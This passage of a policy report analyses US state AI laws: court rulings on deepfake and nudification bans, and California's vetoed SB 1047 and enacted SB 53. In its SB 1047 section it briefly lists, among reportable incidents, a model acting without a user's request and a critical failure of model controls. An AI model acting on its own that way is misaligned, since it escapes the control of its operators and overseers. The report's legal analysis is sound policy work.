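Minnesota's nudification ban of May 2026 fits that forecast. Legislators passed it 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Unlike BIPA in 2008, the ban had a wealthy opponent in xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

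xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued. A company seeking one must show that it will probably win and that it will otherwise suffer harm which no later judgment could repair. Judge Donovan Frank refused. xAI had waited eleven weeks after the law's enactment, and he thought a company that truly feared such harm would have acted sooner. He also took account of the financial and psychological harm to the people in the images, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. But he called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, so the ruling does not establish that the ban is valid.

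### The California election ruling

When reviewing a law that restricts speech, a court usually first asks whether the law is *content-based*, meaning that it applies because of what the speech is about. If so, the court presumes the law invalid and applies *strict scrutiny*, a test few laws pass. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

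Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock 2024 campaign advertisement. Governor Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September that year, and Kohls sued the same day. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, comparing it to "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Other plaintiffs then joined the case, including the satirical news site the Babylon Bee. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a permanent ruling in their favor.

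Mendez found that AB 2839 was content-based because it covered only fakes about candidates, election officials and voting. It also favoured one side of an argument, because it banned fakes that were likely to damage a candidate but not fakes that made her look heroic. It treated speakers differently too, since candidates could publish labelled fakes of themselves while other people could not.

California argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment has long permitted. Judge Mendez replied that those laws generally require harm to a real victim, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and counted damage to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as reputation. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a post that only republished it. Mendez feared that people would use such suits to silence political opponents.

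The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and he cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would not work. The state already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. It could also have limited AB 2839 to false statements about when and where to vote, limited it to fakes that actually interfered with voting, or let only injured candidates sue. Fact-checking was another option, and the plaintiffs' expert said that crowd-sourced notes on social media already worked on a large scale.

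The exemption for satire, which required a label, did not save the law. On many videos the label would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California asked him to apply the more lenient test that courts use for disclosures about campaign money, but he refused because this label would alter a creative work. Removing the rule on lettering size would not have helped either, because the law would still have required labels on jokes but not on more harmful, serious fakes.

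Finally, the judge found the law too vague. For example, a fake video of a candidate promising open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants might please her supporters and put off other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm her prospects. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody that had started the case, the lawyer took no position.

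His order protects only the named plaintiffs, and AB 2839 remains on the statute book, so other people could still be sued under it. California appealed in September 2025.

### Why the platform law failed separately

A court struck down AB 2655, the platform law, under Section 230 rather than the First Amendment. Section 230 is a federal law that prevents an online service from being treated as the publisher of information someone else supplied, and it overrides conflicting state laws. If a user uploads a faked speech to X, an injured candidate may be able to sue the user but generally not X.

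AB 2655 would have let that candidate sue X for failing to block or label the speech. The plaintiffs argued that this treated platforms as the publishers of their users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Mendez agreed that Section 230 displaced the law. He said from the bench that California could not keep any part of it in force because the conflict affected the entire statute, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The final judgment of August 2025 forbids California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble.

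Better drafting could answer many of the objections to AB 2839, but it would do little for AB 2655. A law that holds a platform responsible for its users' posts will conflict with Section 230 no matter how carefully legislators define a deepfake, and a state cannot amend Section 230. That protection is less useful to a company whose own AI generates the image, because it covers information from "another" provider. Courts have yet to settle how far it extends to a chatbot's output.

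### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 was a criminal law and covered more speech than California's AB 2839, though it looked milder because it allowed any fake that carried a suitable label. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, describes it as a disclaimer requirement in its title, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

The Babylon Bee and Hawaii resident Dawn O'Brien challenged the state's deepfake law. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the law three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections.

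Park borrowed much of the Californian reasoning, but the Hawaiian record was weaker. It showed no sign that the legislature had considered any example of a deepfake affecting an election, or any alternative to a ban. The state's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes. He objected that teaching these skills would cost more than a ban, but the Supreme Court does not let a state restrict speech merely to save money.

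The act's breadth also counted against it. It applied to media made with "digital technology", which it did not define, so it might have covered a slightly altered photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person. A speaker could violate it by recklessly ignoring a risk of changing how people voted, even if nobody changed their vote. The judge noted that speakers therefore had to guess at the risks, and officials would decide whether they had guessed wrong.

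Park thought the act would favour one viewpoint in practice, despite its neutral wording, because candidates would not sue over fakes that helped them. She barred the state defendants from enforcing the act against anyone. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over a law that was far too broad.

The Montana case, decided in September 2026, arose from mailers that Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, and his political action committee had already sent out. The mailers showed candidates holding pride flags, and opponents filed complaints under SB 25, a 2025 law on candidate deepfakes in the 60 days before an election. The complaints were later dismissed, but the group sued. Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and suspended its enforcement against Bartel and his committee, according to Yellowstone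 Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). She declined to suspend it for everyone, citing a recent Supreme Court ruling that limits such orders.

Watters pointed in part to SB 25's exemptions for satire and parody, probably because exempting one type of message is itself a distinction based on content. Such an exemption gives a judge another reason to apply strict scrutiny, but a law that covers satire restricts protected speech. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as applying to negative advertisements, which is close to the one-sidedness that troubled Mendez.

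### Why Minnesota's election law is still in force

Minnesota's election law is harsher than any of these. Repeat offenders can face five years in prison, even if they labelled the deepfake. The law has survived because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

Kohls challenged it too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared one of his videos. The trial judge found that Kohls's openly labelled parodies would not fool a reasonable person, so the law did not threaten him. Franson had waited more than a year to sue, which undermined her claim that she needed urgent protection. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, held that the judge had acted within her discretion in denying an injunction, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

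X Corp., the owner of the social network X, brought a separate case. The court put X's constitutional arguments on hold until the Kohls appeal ended but let X argue that Section 230 displaced the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that argument in December 2025 because X lacked *standing*, the real stake in a dispute that a plaintiff needs. Minnesota punishes people who spread a fake with a particular intent, and X had not shown that it ever did so, according to Bloomberg Law's *X’s Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*. FindLaw likewise said that the law does not apply to X, though it may apply to X's users.

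The intent requirement has therefore protected both speakers and the law itself. California's AB 2655 imposed duties on X, which gave the company a reason to sue. Minnesota's law does not cover platforms and has so far avoided the Section 230 problem.

Minnesota's deepfake law may still be struck down when a plaintiff with a stronger claim sues. In August 2026, an appeals court ruled on First Amendment grounds against a different Minnesota law, on election misinformation, in a dispute over a group that wanted to discourage felons who are not in prison from voting (Cox, 2026, *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*). Lies about who may vote are easier to regulate than satire about candidates, so the ruling is a bad sign for the deepfake law.

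### The states' defence of the election laws

California and Hawaii lost in court because of the methods their laws used. Both judges agreed that deepfakes can mislead voters and that a state has a compelling reason to prevent this. Montana's attorney general continues to argue for that state interest. After the September ruling, a spokesperson for his office said Montanans "deserve to know when they're being deceived".

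The best argument for these laws is that other remedies work too slowly. Alvarez, an expert witness for both California and Hawaii, testified that political deepfakes are realistic, spread quickly and stay in people's minds, so corrections arrive too late. A defamation suit is slower still. It might win a defeated candidate some money two years after the vote, but it will not lead to a new election. Education also takes years, so starting it just before an election would be too late.

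The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii answered that written lies also spread fast and persist, yet states cannot ban those. She cited studies showing that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce the spread of false posts. These studies are good evidence that counter-speech works in general, but they do not show that a correction reaches enough voters when a fake appears in the last few hours before an election, which is the case the states worry about most. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so uncertainty on this point helped the plaintiffs.

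The states' case is weaker because they did not limit their laws to those last hours. California's law applied for up to 120 days before an election and Hawaii's for nine months, and both covered damage to a candidate's standing as well as interference with voting. The New Hampshire robocall, which did the most to promote these laws, was an attempt to keep people from the polls, so a much narrower law could have addressed it. Mendez suggested that a law limited to false speech that actually interferes with voting might be valid.

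### Why intimate-image laws fared better

In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court voted 5 to 2 to uphold the state's law against sharing private sexual images. The defendant had discovered nude pictures that a neighbour sent to her fiancé. After the engagement ended, she mailed copies to his relatives to explain why. She argued that the law violated her right to free speech. The court reasoned that the law restricts images because they are private and shared without consent, not because of any message in them, and that speech on purely private matters has less protection. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve a substantial state interest and may not restrict much more speech than necessary.

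Minnesota's Supreme Court also upheld its state's law, but under a stricter test, in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her, which he sent to others and posted online. The court assumed that the law was content-based and applied strict scrutiny, which the California and Hawaii laws later failed. Minnesota's law passed partly because it applies only if someone intentionally shares the image of an identifiable person without consent, and if that person could reasonably have expected it to remain private. It also exempts sharing for purposes such as reporting a crime or serving a legitimate public interest.

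So the level of scrutiny does not fully explain the difference. Much of it comes from whether a court has to establish a past event or make a prediction. A woman can usually say whether she agreed to the release of a picture, but people will tend to follow their politics when predicting whether a parody will cost a candidate votes. As with BIPA, consent gives the law a fairly clear boundary.

Counter-speech also helps the victim of an intimate image less than it helps a political candidate. A candidate can reply to a false video with a true statement, and voters can weigh the two. When a woman's former partner posts a nude picture of her, the harm comes from strangers seeing it, so confirming that it is real does not help her. The public also has an interest in hearing candidates criticised, even unfairly, but almost none in seeing nude pictures of private citizens.

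*Austin* and *Casillas* both concerned real pictures, however, and their reasoning does not fully apply to fakes. A fake nude reveals no private fact about the person's body. If its maker labels it as fake, it may not deceive anyone either, so the usual justification for defamation law is also missing. A state would have to rely more on the victim's humiliation and her right to control the use of her face. Those interests are serious, and the lack of consent is just as clear, but neither court had to decide whether they are enough.

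Nudification bans go further by restricting a tool before anyone has shared an image. That may help a state defend the bans in court, since software that undresses people in photographs involves little expression by itself. But a ban could also block images that the person depicted has agreed to, which may weaken the state's case. Judge Frank will have to address these questions as the xAI case proceeds.

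## What did California's SB 1047 forbid, and why was it vetoed?

On 29 September 2024, twelve days after signing the election-deepfake law AB 2839, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models themselves. The bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic harm before training began and to withhold a finished model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

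### Duties before training

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to the governor applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

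Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risk, including from highly skilled, well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. In planning a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company, for example, might depend on the model.

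The bill's longest requirement was that the company write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The tests had to account for later changes by others, such as removing the model's safeguards or connecting it to new tools. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Senior staff had to make sure it was carried out, and the company had to review it every year.

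The bill required the company to publish the protocol but let it black out trade secrets, confidential information and anything whose release would endanger the public. The attorney general could demand the full version.

SB 1047 did not prescribe particular tests or safeguards, but it required a company's protocol to meet a legal standard of reasonable care. A company therefore could not comply by writing a weak protocol and following it. This is the main difference between SB 1047's protocol and the framework that SB 53 now requires.

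### Duties before and after release

After training a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible, so that investigators of a cyberattack, for example, could tell which model had carried it out.

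These duties would have covered a developer's internal use of a model as well as public releases. For example, a developer would have had to assess its model before using it to write the company's own software, even if it offered the model to no one else. Only training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law would have been exempt.

The bill would have required the developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model or putting it to such use, and another each year after that. The statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, would have had to include the company's assessment of the risk that its own protocol was inadequate. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked the company's compliance every year, and the company would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

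The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed. The bill's examples include the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of a model's controls, and a model acting without a user's request.

The bill also set duties for operators of large computing clusters, since a developer may rent its machines. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and internet addresses, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

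### The deployment prohibition

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond the exempt purposes, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The same rule applied to a "covered model derivative", such as an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software.

The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". The phrase comes from negligence law, where courts broadly weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it, so a small chance of a pandemic could be unreasonable even if a much larger chance of a minor loss was not. No court had applied this test to a general-purpose model, so developers would have had to guess which risks a judge would find unreasonable. A careful developer could still have broken the rule, because the prohibition depended on the remaining risk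 and not on how hard the company had tried to reduce it.

The definition of critical harm was more detailed:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
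- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not say how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties", whereas the first version of the RAISE Act set the number at 100. SB 1047 did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that repeated a chemistry textbook would therefore not have breached the prohibition, even if a terrorist had learned from it, but one that guided the terrorist through the steps that textbooks leave out might well have.

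### Fines and court orders

For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, about the smallest the bill covered, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

The attorney general could have obtained such a fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to meet the bill's definition of "critical harm", so one injured person could have been enough. But a company that skipped its tests and released a dangerous model would have owed no fine under this clause if no such harm had occurred and no threat was imminent.

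The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release without showing that harm had occurred, and this was the only practical way to enforce the prohibition before a disaster. Finding out in time would have been difficult, because the first statement of compliance was due after release. Earlier information would have come from the developer's safety protocol or from an employee. The bill protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even from a model too small for the bill's other duties.

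### How the bill changed

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The table compares the final text with the March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised it, and the June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered.

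| | March | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same as in June |
| Safety standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Training at an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
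| Release at an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board without the division |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

Some of the June changes made the bill stricter. The privacy committee added outside audits and removed the "limited duty exemption", the final version of a provision for developers who could rule out hazardous capabilities in advance. But by June the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, and developers no longer needed to be able to shut down modified copies outside their control. Wiener later said he had made significant changes to accommodate open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models.

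The August amendments made larger concessions. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and advised the attorney general on violations. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) attributed these changes to industry advice. The best-known adviser was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Wiener said he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

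The final text also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A developer would have found it hard to give assurance that a new kind of model was safe, since its safety might depend on misuse that nobody had foreseen. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, which a court can compare with what other companies did. The bill listed the quality of a company's protocol among the evidence of care, so a good protocol would have given the company some legal protection.

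The limits on enforcement also changed. According to the privacy committee's June summary, the attorney general could obtain injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The summary mentioned no such condition for fines. The final text applied the condition to fines and removed it for injunctions. The state could therefore no longer fine a company for poor precautions alone, but it could ask a court to stop a dangerous release before harm occurred or was imminent. Zeff described the overall result as less state power over AI laboratories, which is a fair description of the state's power to punish.

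### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May 2024, after three committees had approved it with no votes against. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, according to the official *Assembly Daily Journal* (California State Assembly, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported 41–9, presumably from an early count. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the legislative history.

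Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill became weaker. Senators were probably responding both to the text and to the campaign against the bill, which had grown a great deal since May. In the Assembly, seven Democrats opposed the bill, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, and two Republicans supported it.

On the day it voted on SB 1047, the Assembly also voted 59 to 8 to approve AB 2655, which required platforms to block or label election deepfakes. No Democrat voted against AB 2655, and all seven who opposed SB 1047 voted for it. AB 2655 also imposed duties on large technology companies, so those seven were not simply against regulating the industry.

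### The case for the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. They argued that the leading companies already acknowledged severe risks and had promised to manage them, but nobody could enforce those promises. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

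The privacy committee agreed and called the requirements "not onerous". It argued that the assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures the developers already claimed to follow. If so, the bill would have added little cost for careful companies, while less careful ones would have had to catch up or risk a lawsuit.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, supported the bill, and Hinton said that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk backed it too, although his company xAI was developing large models. Wiener's office claimed that polls showed overwhelming public support but did not give the figures in its statement on the veto. It cited a survey in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, though that does not show that they supported the bill.

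Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for amendments, including removal of the Frontier Model Division and much less enforcement before harm occurred. After the August changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. He added that the company was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. The letter helped Wiener because it came from a company the bill would have regulated.

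### The case against it

OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Trade bodies including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed it. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described an uproar in the industry even as the August amendments made the bill more acceptable to the industry.

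OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier models, because the models raise national security questions and differing state laws would slow the industry. The argument was serious, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so leaving the matter to Congress meant having no binding rule for the time being.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's Democratic critics in Congress, whose district lies in Silicon Valley, objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as misinformation and sexual deepfakes. But SB 1047 did not stop California from passing separate laws on those harms, which it was doing that summer.

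Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source software. Hardly any start-ups would have had direct duties under the bill, because very few would have spent $100 million on a single training run. The investors' stronger concern was that large companies such as Meta might stop giving away their models, which would hurt the many start-ups that build products on them.

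Open-source developers worried that they would be liable for what others did with their models, Maginative reported. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its safeguards for far less than the model cost to train.

The final text partly addressed this worry. The shutdown duty did not apply to downloaded copies, and anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning became responsible as a developer. The definition of a derivative seems to leave out cheaply fine-tuned copies, perhaps through a drafting error. But the original developer still had to account for later modifications in its testing, and it could not release the model if doing so would materially enable a critical harm. The bill might well have prevented the open release of a model whose only protection was a safeguard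 that users could easily remove. Supporters would have considered that a success, because such a model could be the most dangerous kind to publish. Still, opponents were right that the bill would have burdened open releases more than models a company kept under its own control.

### The veto message and the text

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His objections concerned the bill's design and the evidence for it. He did not mention open-source models.

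Newsom first questioned the threshold, asking whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks. SB 1047 used both, since it would not have prohibited a model for its size alone. A developer could have released a large model that proved harmless after completing the required assessment and safeguards. Newsom's criticism therefore applies much more to the paperwork, which the bill would have required even for harmless large models, than to the ban.

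Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill left a gap, since a biology model that cost $20 million to train could have been very dangerous but would not have been covered unless someone had built it from a covered model. Starting in 2027, state officials could have lowered the computing threshold, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million minimum. The obvious remedy was to cover more models, which the industry would have resisted even harder. The bill would still have reduced the risk from large models, and Newsom gave no evidence that the public would have mistaken it for complete protection.

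Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is accurate, and it is the veto message's clearest statement of a preference for regulating uses. If a shop used a frontier model to answer questions about opening hours, the model's developer would still have had all its duties under the bill, but the shop would have had none unless it had fine-tuned the model at enormous cost.

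Newsom's approach works well for risks that depend on where a system is used, such as bias in choosing job applicants, but less well for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use a general-purpose chatbot without declaring that purpose. A rule for power stations or hospitals would not cover that use, but a rule for the developer might.

Newsom's most general objection was that the bill lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science". Wiener called this "patently absurd" and pointed to the leading AI experts who had helped write it. Expert support does not show that the danger existed, though, and the privacy committee had said that the bill was about models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". But the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring tests, records and incident reports. Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe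 before acting, but he did not say how much evidence would be enough. After the veto he turned to a group of experts for that analysis.

Wiener gave KQED a different answer. He said people were already trying to cause the harms the bill described, and the question was whether AI would make it easier for them to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that those harms were science fiction, but it leaves open how much a model at the bill's threshold would help them.

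Newsom's final concern was that rules must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 did more to address this than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds and issued new guidance every year, and its rules on audits had to be consistent with federal guidance. The bill's standard of reasonable care would also have become stricter as companies improved their methods. But changing the basic decision to regulate developers of expensive models, the part of the bill Newsom disliked most, would have required new legislation.

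Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill in the veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a law may burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But they require different amendments, and Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. The blogger thezvi, a supporter of the bill, argued that most of its safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes much of the bill fairly but omits the deployment prohibition, the part a company could not satisfy through its own policy.

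The legislature did not vote on overriding the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were short of the 54 needed there.

### The bills Newsom signed instead

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with "over a dozen" bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He praised the legislature for its proposals on current risks, including deepfakes, misinformation and threats to privacy and critical infrastructure. In effect, he treated the narrow laws as a better way to regulate AI, the opposite of what we would expect if the precedent argument were right.

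Some of that session's other laws partly resembled SB 1047. CMSWire noted that SB 896 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to work with companies that host large language models to analyse potential threats to critical infrastructure, a task comparable to SB 1047's risk assessments. It also cited AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose information about their AI training data. Neither law prevents a company from releasing a dangerous model.

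A law that addresses a known risk can still be unsound. Newsom had just signed the election-deepfake laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Three days after he vetoed SB 1047, Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839.

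## How did SB 53 become a disclosure law?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second bill on frontier models. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the state about certain incidents, but it does not prohibit them from deploying models. This approach came from a report Newsom had commissioned, but in the summer of 2025 legislators removed much of the outside checking the report had recommended.

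### The report Newsom commissioned

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill.

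Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their expertise and have them publish what they find. But outsiders also need ways to check a company's claims, such as independent evaluations, reports of harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers. The state can then use this evidence to decide what further rules it needs.

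The group partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It argued that good evidence includes modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened. On that view, a legislature can act before a disaster. But the group also thought the science of evaluating AI was immature, so it favoured policies that would produce more evidence.

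Its historical cases came from the internet, energy policy and consumer products. The best known is tobacco, whose manufacturers knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The tobacco case is a good argument for making companies publish the results they already have, but a weaker one for relying on publication alone, because a company cannot disclose a danger it has never tested for.

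The group wanted more disclosure about training data, security, testing before release and effects afterwards. It also recommended "safe harbors" that protect outside evaluators from legal action. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) includes several of the group's more detailed recommendations. The group said that developers should have to report harmful events, while users could do so voluntarily. It wanted whistleblower protection to cover more than breaches of the law, since a company that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. It also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

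### How the bill changed

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, three weeks before the final report appeared. At that stage the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. According to LegiScan, one Senate committee had recommended it for the consent calendar, the list for uncontroversial bills. The Assembly then amended the text four times, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of support for the law that Newsom signed.

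By mid-July SB 53 had become a bill to carry out the report's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved that version without a dissenting vote. The table compares it with the final version.

| | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million |
| Deaths that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50, counting serious injuries |
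| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees |
| Risk assessments for models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
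| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The lower death threshold made the bill stricter, but most of the other changes weakened it. Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee said legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

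Dropping the audits mattered most, because they would have given an outsider regular access to a company's records. The committee noted that the audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Dropping contractors from the whistleblower rules also reduced outside scrutiny, since companies often hire contractors to test their models. The final bill therefore kept more of the report's trust in companies than of its emphasis on verifying their claims.

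The Assembly passed the final text 59–7, and the Senate accepted it 29–8. SB 1047 had passed the same stages 48–16 and 30–9. The milder SB 53 met far less opposition in the Assembly, but the Senate vote barely changed.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was the only large frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It wrote in its letter that it would prefer federal regulation, but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that the bill would formalise what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did, and would stop competition from tempting companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. This argument implies that the bill required little new from companies already publishing safety policies, and would become useful if one of them later wanted to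 stop.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" was excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries sent to the state. They also wanted the bill to clarify that a developer was not responsible for a model that someone else had substantially modified.

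Their other main objection was that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from smaller companies, and the working group's own warning about size thresholds supported them. But legislators had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents, which widened that gap. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

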